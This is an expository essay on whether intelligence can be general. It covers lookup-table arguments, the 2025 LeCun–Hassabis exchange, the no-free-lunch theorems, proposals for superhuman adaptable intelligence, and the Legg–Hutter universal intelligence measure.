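There are as many 30-word messages as bits that the observable universe could hold. A table with a one-bit reply to each message, such as "yes" or "no", would fill the universe, and a table for 31-word messages would need 10,000 universes. Block suggests cutting the vocabulary to Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words, but that only raises the limit from 30 words to about 41.

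Pictures are no easier to list. A grid of 20 by 20 black and white dots can show 2⁴⁰⁰ different pictures, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, so a robot could not store a table that covered even single images at this very low resolution.

Most 30-word sequences are gibberish, so the machine might need replies only to sensible English. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) uses an estimate that English carries about five bits of information per word, because context makes many words easy to guess. At that rate, there are about 10¹²⁰ sensible 80-word passages, each of which takes 24 seconds to say at the 200 words a minute he assumes.

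In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculates how long a test a memorising machine could pass. He first makes the generous assumption that it can store one bit in every cube a Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) across. A machine the size of the universe could then pass a test of about 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, and so larger, the limit would rise by only 0.6 seconds. But a machine that size couldn't fetch most of its replies in time, since a signal from the far side would take billions of years to arrive. Counting only the storage that light could reach during the test lowers the limit to 27 seconds, and a stricter bound on storage lowers it to 18. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit would be less than six seconds.

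The table for an hour-long test would far exceed any of these limits. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, which assumes that a conversation has a hundred 20-word sentences, each chosen from a million billion meaningful ones. McDermott allows longer and stranger messages and gets a table with about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries.

### Why almost every long message is a new instance

A system that had stored replies to 10¹²⁰ of the 60-word messages would cover one in every 10¹²⁰ of them. If the judge chose a message at random, the system would almost certainly have no reply stored for it.

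People often repeat phrases such as "How are you?", so a small set of stock replies can keep a conversation going for a while. But even ordinary sentences soon become too varied to store. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues, whose figure Block cites, estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 100 billion people had each spoken a different one every second for a hundred years, they would have used about one in three billion of them.

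A system that handles long messages must therefore compress, which means storing something much shorter than the full list of replies. It must also generalise, which means responding properly to messages it has never received. In McDermott's example, the judge mentions that his name is Pradeep and warns that he will ask about it later. A complete table needs a separate set of entries for every possible name. A program with one storage slot for the name needs only one set of entries, and it works even for names its programmers never thought of.

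Arithmetic allows far more compression. *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* describes a room in which someone who cannot add follows a book of instructions for adding twenty ten-digit numbers. Each number has 10¹⁰ possible values, so a book listing every sum would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, while one explaining how to add in columns would need a few pages. But the person would learn to add by following those pages, and the paper concludes that nobody could produce the right behaviour without the appropriate mental qualities.

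A table can be compressed only if its answers follow a pattern. A table of that size filled with random numbers would almost certainly have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible tables. Sensible conversation must be highly patterned, since people manage it with about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between brain cells.

Shieber also shows how a short test can give evidence that a machine generalises. Suppose it responds sensibly to at least 750 of 1,000 messages chosen at random from all possible messages of a certain length. If it could handle fewer than half of all such messages, the chance of a result this good would be about one in 10²⁷. Shieber can then conclude that the machine could handle at least half of them. If no physical store could hold that many replies, the machine must be doing something other than looking them up.

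### Whether the size of the table matters

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that philosophers pay too much attention to whether something is finite or infinite. He thinks it is more useful to ask how quickly the time or memory a task needs grows as the task gets longer. When two people add numbers in columns, one extra digit in each number adds one column, but it makes a table of all the sums a hundred times larger. The column method's growth is polynomial, meaning that the work rises no faster than some fixed power of the length, while the table's growth is exponential. A finite limit on length hides this difference, since both methods give the right answer for every pair of numbers up to that limit.

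Aaronson uses a lookup table of his own against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can do something that no computer can. Suppose two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one of them decides that the other is conscious. A table of everything the second person would say is finite, so a computer could in principle give exactly the same replies. Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks computers could never pass the Turing test has to argue about the computing resources required, for example by claiming that no program can be much more efficient than the table. He knows of no compelling evidence for that claim, and thinks that even if it were true, mathematicians of the time would have little hope of proving it.

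Some of the critics whom Aaronson discusses accept that a giant lookup table would understand nothing, but reply that such a table could never exist. They argue that a program small enough to exist would need abstract concepts and an ability to learn and reason, as we expect of a mind. On this view, two systems with identical behaviour could differ in whether they have minds because one is vastly larger than the other. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but doesn't endorse it. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) is more sceptical, arguing that code that mostly computes answers without solving problems has no relevance to the philosophy of mind.

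### Possible in principle

Block's reply to every calculation of the table's size is that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single imaginable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Shieber grants this point and defends the Turing test only as a test of machines that could physically exist.

Someone who argues that no task need ever be new cannot use the same rejoinder. They rely on physics to show that the number of tasks is finite, so they cannot ignore physics when they claim that a system could cover them all. Block suggests that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that the whole table could fit inside something the size of a human head. Shieber replies that the limit on information holds however finely matter divides. But if Block were right, a bounded region could have infinitely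 many distinguishable states, and the first premise of the argument for a finite number of tasks would be false.

In *Unphysically large finite computer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for machines of this sort, which are vastly larger than anything that could fit into our universe, if physical law is roughly what it seems to be. He guesses that a clever civilisation might get 10¹⁰⁰ computations out of the universe, which is fewer than Lloyd's limit allows. One of his examples of an impossible number is 9^(9^(9⁹)). The number of digits in it is itself a number about 370 million digits long. The number of tasks that exist for the observable universe is larger still.

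Yudkowsky writes that a computation of this size is, in practice, equivalent to one that needs a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can do what no Turing machine can, such as solve the halting problem. Theorists still find unphysically large computers useful because they can describe an idea exactly before working out how to make it efficient, and because these computers avoid some of the mathematical traps of infinity. A system "with enough time and memory" could have met every task if it ran on an unphysically large computer, but this does not show that the same is true of a computer someone could build.

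A lookup table is feasible when the set of tasks is small. A noughts-and-crosses board has nine squares, each of which is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. A cheap computer can store a good move for every one of them, so no position will be new to it. A machine in some larger universe could likewise store a response to everything that might happen in ours, but that universe would have more possible tasks of its own.

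### Whether a new instance is a novel task

A cashier who adds up a basket of shopping that nobody has bought before is not doing anything new in the ordinary sense. Aaronson makes a similar point about knowledge. Most people have never seen it stated that 83,190 is composite (divisible by a whole number other than 1 and itself), but they can confirm it at once because it ends in zero. He suggests that knowing something often means having a procedure that can answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. If so, a new question from that family is just another instance of the same task.

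Whether a task is new to a system then depends on both the task and the system's method. *Artificial Addition* describes an imaginary world where nobody understands how addition works and pocket calculators rely on a giant table of sums typed in by hand. Such a calculator cannot do a sum missing from the table until someone supplies the answer, whereas a real calculator could work out the same sum routinely. The huge number of possible messages would make a pure lookup table fail, because every task missing from its list is new to it, but that number hardly matters for a system with a good general method.

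The method also has to be fast enough. Aaronson points out that many people can quickly check that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but would struggle if asked for the prime factors of 1,591. They could find them by dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), reaching 37 on the twelfth attempt. For a number with 300 digits, this could take more divisions than could be done in the age of the universe. A system that knew only this method could factor the number in principle, but it would need a new method to finish the task. Trying every possibility works in principle for any finite task whose answers the system can check, so if speed didn't matter, hardly any such task would count as new.

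Even a complete table of messages would leave some tasks undone. If a team had written Block's table in 1500, it would contain the question "How do I clear the browser's cache?", because it covers every string of letters that someone could type. The team could sensibly have stored the reply "What is a browser?", which would let the machine pass as a clerk of the time but wouldn't help anyone clear the cache. Block discusses a milder case, in which the judge asks about the latest events in the Middle East. He answers that an intelligent being need not follow the news, and that the programmers could update the table from time to time. That is enough for his purposes, since he only needs the machine to seem intelligent. But the right answer to the judge's question changes from year to year, so the programmers would have new work even though no new question had been added.

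## LeCun and Hassabis on whether any intelligence is general

A good method lets a system do many tasks it has never met, but not every task. Adding in columns, for example, doesn't help anyone recognise a face. In December 2025 the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether any mind, human or artificial, has abilities broad enough to count as general. LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was about to leave Meta. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind.

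### The exchange

LeCun started the argument on The Information Bottleneck podcast, in *EP20* (2025), published on 15 December. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". People use the term to mean human-level intelligence, he argued, but human intelligence is highly specialised, and its generality is "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which he thinks humans play badly because they have too little memory to explore many possible continuations. He also mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Computers could do calculus decades ago, for example, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

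Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence, a formal idea from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to do well across all computable environments. Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he argued that in theory such a system can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and AI foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data, as "approximate Turing Machines". As for chess, he found it amazing that brains "evolved for hunter gathering" had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that Musk wrote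 "Demis is right".

LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words. According to Benzinga, he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He conceded that the brain is Turing-complete in theory, meaning it could carry out any computation a Turing machine can, but said it is very inefficient at most computations when time and memory are limited. He added that a brain can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, and gave a supporting calculation.

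In February 2026 LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they confuse two kinds of intelligence, because they think humans have neither. They are also more guarded than LeCun was in December, calling it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete.

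### The optic nerve count

LeCun's calculation starts from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either active or inactive at a given moment, the nerve can carry 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A yes-or-no visual task, such as deciding whether a picture contains a cat, is a function that assigns an answer to every pattern. Two fibres have four patterns, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. Three fibres have eight patterns and 2⁸ = 256 functions. A million fibres have 2^(2^1,000,000) functions, or roughly 2^(10³⁰¹⁰³⁰).

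LeCun then estimates how many of these functions a brain could represent. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, a complete description of the connections takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. Each can give only one set of immediate answers to the patterns, so brains can represent at most that many of the functions. The true number must be much lower, because many arrangements of synapses would give the same answers and many others would not work at all.

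The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. An eye with only 52 fibres would have more functions than there are possible brains, because 2⁵² is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵.

LeCun gave an earlier version of the argument in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. He gave the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is actually the number of patterns, but drew the same conclusion, that "we are ridiculously specialized". He said people don't notice this because they can't imagine tasks outside their comprehension. He compared these tasks to the details of a gas. We can measure its pressure and temperature, but describing these takes far fewer bits than describing the position and momentum of every molecule, and we call the rest heat. LeCun thought the molecules' motion might have a strong structure that humans are not wired to perceive.

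By LeCun's measure, every physical system is ridiculously specialised. A brain that used all 10¹²⁰ bits the observable universe could hold would have at most 2^(10¹²⁰) different settings, still a vanishing share of the 2^(10³⁰¹⁰³⁰) possible functions. This fits LeCun's claim that no intelligence is general, but the measure is a poor way to compare systems because it gives a score that rounds to zero per cent both for a thermostat, which computes one function, and for a human brain, which can be set up to compute a vast number.

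### Functions that nobody could ask for

A task is a demand, so somebody has to specify what would satisfy it. The most direct way to specify one of LeCun's functions is to list its output for every pattern, which takes about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ bits, far more than the observable universe could hold.

Some functions have much shorter descriptions, such as "answer yes if more than half the fibres are active". The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that produces it in some fixed programming language. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a formula for how rare short descriptions are. A randomly chosen string of n bits has a chance of no more than 2^(1−k) of having complexity n − k or less, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of n − k bits or less. Fewer than one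 function in 10²⁹ therefore has a description even 100 bits shorter than its full list of answers, and a typical function has no description that would fit in the universe.

Setting a task by pointing at something doesn't avoid the problem. Someone could show a learner a machine and ask it to predict the machine's answers. If the machine follows fixed rules, a plan of the machine describes the function, and the machine has to fit in the universe. If the machine tosses a coin for every new picture, only the pictures it has already received have fixed answers.

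The size of the share that a brain could cover depends on which functions count as tasks:

| Set | Size at most |
|---|---|
| All yes-or-no functions of a million fibres | about 2^(10³⁰¹⁰³⁰) |
| Functions with a description that fits in the observable universe | about 2^(10¹²⁰) |
| Functions that brains could represent | 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) |
| Functions with a description of up to one megabyte | about 2^(8 × 10⁶) |

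Brains could still cover only a tiny fraction of the functions in the second row, but no person could read a description of 10¹²⁰ bits. LeCun's argument requires more tasks than there are possible brains, so it has to count tasks with descriptions of about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 400 terabytes. For any task that people could describe to one another in a megabyte, the count leaves open whether some possible brain could do it.

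The count also leaves out how few patterns an eye ever receives. Someone who saw ten different pictures a second for 80 years, without sleeping, would see about 25 billion. Storing a separate yes or no for each would take 25 billion bits, and LeCun's estimate for the brain is over 100,000 times that. People remember far less than this comparison suggests, but that is a fact about how brains work and can't be established by counting functions.

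LeCun came close to this objection himself in 2019, when he joked that every string of bits is random except the ones you can write down.

### Tasks that people can set but do badly

What remains of LeCun's point is that people do badly at some tasks that are easy to describe. His best example, also from 2019, is a surgeon who cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. The signal still carries the same information, and about 2.3 megabytes are enough to record the new order. LeCun says there is "no way in hell" that the child would learn to see as well as other people. Nerve cells in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, which works because neighbouring points in the world usually belong together. After the operation, signals from neighbouring points would arrive at unconnected cells.

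LeCun's example of the child is hypothetical, but Goldblum and colleagues tried something similar with artificial networks. They used convolutional networks, which LeCun compares to the visual cortex and which also assume that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained the networks on these images. Although the pixels' positions had no meaning, the networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to new rows. This suggests that a learner built for one kind of structure can be useful on data that lacks it. The result is consistent with LeCun's claim, which was only that the child would see less well.

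A simpler task is to say whether the number of active fibres is odd. The instruction takes one sentence, but nobody could do it at a glance. Someone with a printout of the fibres and a pencil could do it by going through them one at a time, like the two-state Turing machine that checks a row of 1s. At one fibre per second this would take eleven and a half days, while an ordinary computer would need a fraction of a second. LeCun could cite the slowness as evidence that human intelligence is specialised, and Hassabis could cite the correct answer as evidence that it is general.

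The two sides agree about how well Magnus Carlsen plays chess but disagree about what to compare him with. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Carlsen, often described as the best human player ever, is good only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him is no longer hard. Hassabis grants that Carlsen's memory and thinking time are limited and is impressed by what he does with them.

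### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides also appeal to a mathematical result about learning, the no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. According to these theorems, if all possible problems are equally likely, every algorithm does equally well on average on cases it has not yet seen.

Suppose, for example, that a learner has to work out a yes-or-no function of two bits. It sees that the answers for 00, 01 and 10 are all "no" and has to guess the answer for 11. Two functions fit, one that always gives "no" and one that gives "yes" only for 11. If they are equally likely, the learner has a 50% chance of being right whatever it guesses. The same holds for all eight combinations of answers it could have seen, so any fixed rule for guessing is right for exactly eight of the 16 possible functions.

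The assumption that all problems are equally likely does most of the work. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. For average scores, this means multiplying the algorithm's score on each problem by the probability of that problem and adding up the results:

expected score = Σ P(f) × score on f

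Here f stands for a problem and P(f) for its probability. If the function that always gives "no" is nine times as likely as the other one, a learner that guesses "no" will be right 90% of the time.

Wolpert assumes that all problems are equally likely to show how much we rely on other assumptions, not because he recommends believing it. Scientists often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data and picking the algorithm that predicts it best. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that predicts it worst. If all problems are equally likely, the two procedures perform equally well on average. Everybody prefers cross-validation, so everybody must be assuming something about which problems the world contains, but Wolpert thinks this assumption is very hard to write down.

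A related theorem covers search problems, such as finding the highest point on a map by checking one place at a time. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the exact condition under which all search algorithms do equally well on a set of equally likely problems. The set must be closed under permutation, which means that if it contains a map, it also contains every map made by shuffling the heights among the places. Real landscapes don't form such a set, because shuffling the heights of the Alps would destroy the slopes a climber could follow.

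Closed sets are also rare. Shuffling a yes-or-no function of two bits doesn't change its number of yeses, so a closed set must include all or none of the functions with a given number of yeses. That number runs from zero to four, so only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of these functions are closed. Igel and Toussaint extend the theorem to problems with unequal probabilities. According to *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), all algorithms then do equally well only if every shuffled version of a problem is as likely as the original.

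Hassabis concludes from the theorem that a finite system has to specialise somewhat. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue for a stronger claim, that an intelligence able to do "literally anything computable" is not feasible. They also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better.

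The energy argument works only if each task needs its own share of energy, but someone who has learned to add in columns can do any number of sums without learning anything more. The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. If all problems were equally likely, a specialist would do no better on unseen cases than a generalist or random guessing. A specialist does well when its assumptions suit the problems it meets, and a generalist can do well for the same reason if its problems have something in common.

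Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are alike in that their data are simple. If all data sets were equally likely, nearly all would be incompressible, and a learner could find no pattern in them. The researchers show that real data sets compress well. They also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate, and that even untrained language models had some bias towards simple sequences. They conclude that a single learner can handle a wide range of problems if it can represent many functions but favours simple ones.

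*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also rejects using the no free lunch theorem to argue against general-purpose algorithms, because treating all problems as equally likely amounts to assuming that past data provide no evidence about new cases.

Wolpert replies to such arguments that showing some problems are more likely than others does not show which algorithm suits them, so a defender of simplicity still has to justify the claim that the world favours simple problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) responds that a more basic question is why anyone should assign probabilities to all possible problems.

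LeCun's count also weights all functions equally, so a function that nobody could describe counts as much as recognising a face. The brain's share is tiny under that weighting. If we weight functions by how often someone needs them, nearly all the weight falls on functions with short descriptions, and the brain's share could be large. We can't tell how large from the count, because that depends on which tasks people need and how well brains do them.

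### Turing machines with limited time and memory

Hassabis's theoretical claim holds for all of LeCun's functions. Each has finitely many inputs and is therefore computable, and a system with enough memory could learn it by storing the answer to every pattern, which would require about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ labelled pictures. This system would be a version of Block's lookup table, which Block thought no more intelligent than a toaster. If generality only means being able to learn anything with unlimited time, memory and data, a system can be general without being intelligent.

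A computer that can run every program also can't necessarily find the right one. An old desktop computer with an endless supply of disks would be Turing-complete, but it would learn nothing until someone installed a program that learns. Trying every program in turn, shortest first, would work in principle, but even if the whole universe had been used as a computer throughout its history, at one operation per program, it could have tried only programs of up to about 50 characters. To find longer ones, a learner needs some idea of where to look, which is the specialisation that Hassabis accepts.

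Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines still rules out one kind of limit on people. A pocket calculator can't learn chess, even with unlimited time, because its circuits perform a fixed set of operations. People aren't restricted in this way, because they can learn new procedures from one another, and when their memories are too small they can use paper or build computers. This is compatible with LeCun's conclusion that brains are inefficient at most computations.

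Whether people are general in a practical sense then depends on what they have learned to do. Our distant ancestors never had to prove a theorem or land a 747, so people have learned tasks that evolution didn't prepare them for. But Hassabis's examples are not a fair sample of possible tasks. People invented chess for people to play, and they designed the 747's cockpit for human hands and eyes. As LeCun put it in 2019, we are general with respect to the things we can apprehend. A fairer sample would include tasks that nobody chose to suit human abilities, such as the one with the scrambled nerve.

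### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to stop aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI). They sort the existing definitions by two questions. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: all of them, all the important ones, those that humans can do, or the important ones that humans can do. A useful definition, they argue, must describe something feasible, must be consistent in calling it general, and must allow people to measure progress. They reject every definition they examine, including one from Hassabis:

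| AGI as... | Objection |
|---|---|
| doing nearly any cognitive task that humans can do (Hassabis) | Not consistent: it covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Not consistent: human thinking is not general |
| achieving goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible: the range includes every computable environment |
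| outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not assessable: the list of work to test keeps growing |

The charge of inconsistency is weaker than the others because it depends on "general" meaning "without limits", and a general hospital doesn't treat every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are quibbling over a word. They reply that the word matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because people who believe humans are general may try to copy humans and aim too low.

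Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks that humans can't. It need not be able to do any of them at the start. They propose to measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills, since the number of possible skills is "effectively unbounded" and nobody could test them all. They favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and build world models, which predict the consequences of actions. They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry is, in their view, unlikely to fold proteins as well as one that does nothing else.

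They allow an exception for a system that contains its own specialists, for example by sending different problems to different parts of the network. This brings them closer to Hassabis than the title of their paper suggests. If one part of a system can learn to predict how proteins fold and another can learn to do laundry, its users may not care whether it is one generalist or a set of specialists. Goldblum and colleagues found that using cross-validation to choose automatically among many models loses little accuracy, so a single learning system could select its own specialists.

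Speed of learning is a better guide than a list of skills to how a system will handle new tasks, because a system can have a long list and still fail at the first task that isn't on it. LeCun has since made a similar point against today's language models. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." Bennett started from the premise that tasks are finite and reached a related conclusion, that intelligence lies in needing few examples to learn.

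But learning speed is hard to compare without knowing what a system knew beforehand. A lookup table that already contains the answers to a test would seem to learn the task instantly. A pianist learns the organ faster than a beginner does because she has played a keyboard before, and she may be no better at learning in general. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the AI researcher François Chollet's definition as the closest to their own. His definition takes prior knowledge and experience into account, but their measure, as they state it, is speed alone.

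SAI covers tasks outside the human domain only if they have "utility", a condition that Goldfeder and colleagues added to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks. The larger gap is that, as they admit, they "have not as of yet precisely defined utility". Their candidates include economic value and social agreement, but they leave the choice to others and call it largely separate from their argument.

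The choice affects their measure because an average speed depends on how much each task counts, just as Wolpert's expected score depends on the probability of each problem. Suppose one system learns chess in one hour and bookkeeping in nine, while another learns chess in six hours and bookkeeping in two. If the two skills count equally, the second system is faster, averaging four hours against five. If chess carries 90% of the weight, the first is faster, averaging 1.8 hours against 5.6.

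## Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure and its infinite set of environments

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives a formula for the universal intelligence that Hassabis distinguished from general intelligence. The paper surveys definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and reduces them to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Each environment includes a goal, so it serves as a task. The formula expresses the agent's ability as a number, giving a weight to every task a computer could set.

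### The formula

The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, which can be any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the agent's next observation and reward.
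- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal Turing machine, the reference machine.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

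One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses the number of heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. To belong to E, the game would have to pay less and less over time, so that the total reward never passed 1.

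Researchers more often keep total reward finite by reducing each later reward by a fixed percentage. Legg and Hutter avoid this because it would limit how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess, and any limit would be too short for some task.

The factor 2^(−K) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the best explanation is the simplest one that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers but gives 58 next. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do well in simple environments, so giving those environments more weight rewards that preference. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports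 measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### A sum with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments. One rewards the agent for pressing two buttons alternately, another for giving up a small reward to get a larger one later, and the third for winning at chess. Perfect play earns a reward of 1 in each. The program lengths below are invented, and real ones would be much longer.

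| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Reward of a simple learner | Reward of a chess machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wait for a larger reward | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.275 | 0.016 |

The learner's total is 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 = 0.275, and the chess machine's is 1/64. Legg and Hutter similarly expect Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, to score very low. They are unsure how people would score, because human brains specialise in processing input from the human senses. They suggest that some learning algorithms might score higher than people.

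The ranking also depends on the reference machine. If a different machine had a two-bit program for chess and a six-bit program for the button game, the chess machine would score 0.25 and the learner about 0.09. Switching reference machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

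*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". It also showed that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible score, behave disastrously. One could require a machine that some standard machine can imitate with a short program, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone would then have to choose the standard machine.

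### Environments that no physical machine could run

E is infinite because it contains a different game for each whole number n. In game n, the agent earns a reward of 1 if it presses the left button exactly n times and then the right button, and otherwise earns nothing. E is still countable, because every environment in it has a finite program and finite programs can be listed.

Only finitely many programs have 10¹²⁰ bits or fewer, so all but finitely many of the environments in E have no description that would fit in the observable universe. Each of these environments has a tiny weight.

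Other environments have short descriptions but are far too big to run. One example is the counting game for n = 9^(9^(9⁹)), a number that takes only a few extra characters to specify. To tell whether the agent had pressed the button the right number of times, the environment would need a counter with more digits than the observable universe has bits. K doesn't depend on the memory or time a program uses, so this game can have the same weight as a playable game whose shortest program is equally long. Therefore, not all the environments that physics rules out have tiny weights.

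### How slowly the weights shrink

The weights add up to at most 1 because the reference machine accepts only self-delimiting programs, meaning that no program is the beginning of a longer one. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The sequence has a 1/8 chance of beginning with any given three-bit program. It can't begin with two different programs, so the chances for all programs add up to at most 1. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a proof along these lines. The total weight of the environments after the first N in a list therefore shrinks to zero as N grows.

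Each extra bit halves a program's weight but also roughly doubles the number of possible programs, and these effects nearly cancel. Complicated environments may therefore matter more than *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) suggests when it states that performance on environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines an agent's score.

A simple code illustrates this. Each program begins with a number n, which gives how many bits of content follow. Writing n takes 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits in a standard self-delimiting code, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The content can be any string of n bits. If each program has a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the program's total number of bits, the weights add up to exactly 1. Programs of more than 100 bits have about 1.3% of the total weight, and programs of more than 1,000 bits still have about 0.1%, so making the limit ten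 times longer reduces the remaining weight only by a factor of about twelve.

The true weights, 2^(−K), shrink at least as slowly, apart from a constant factor. Bauwens (2013), in *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness*, compares them with any series of non-negative numbers that a program can generate and whose sum is finite. The weight left after N terms is always at least a positive constant times the part of that sum left after N terms. One such series, 1/(n log n (log log n)²), with logarithms to base 2 and n starting at 3, adds up to about 1, and about 5% of the sum remains after 10¹²⁰ terms. The constant depends on the series and the reference machine and could be very small, so 5% is not an estimate of the weight that remains in Legg and Hutter's sum. The weights cannot shrink too slowly, however, and must fall below 1/(n log n log log n) infinitely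 often, because numbers of that size would add up to infinity (an exercise in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025).

The decline is so slow because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The total weight of the remaining counting games can't become tiny until the list has passed 9^(9^(9⁹)) and every other number that a short program can print. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) relates the number of terms needed to bring the remainder of such a series below 2^(−b) to the longest running time of any b-bit program that eventually stops. No general procedure can calculate that time, because it would solve the halting problem: we could run any b-bit program for that long and check whether it had stopped.

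A finite number of environments therefore determines an agent's score to any chosen accuracy, but no general method can compute that number. If two agents' scores on those environments differ by more than the total weight of the remaining ones, the remaining environments can't reverse the ranking, but they might if the scores are closer.

### Chollet's limit to human experience

Some researchers prefer to narrow the set of tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) first considers how much new tasks can differ from those a system has met. A program that recognises cats in new photographs generalises locally, because it handles new cases of a known task. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly, across a category of related tasks. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. To test for it,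 Chollet wants tasks that are new to the developers as well as the system, since developers can solve a known task themselves and build the solution into the system.

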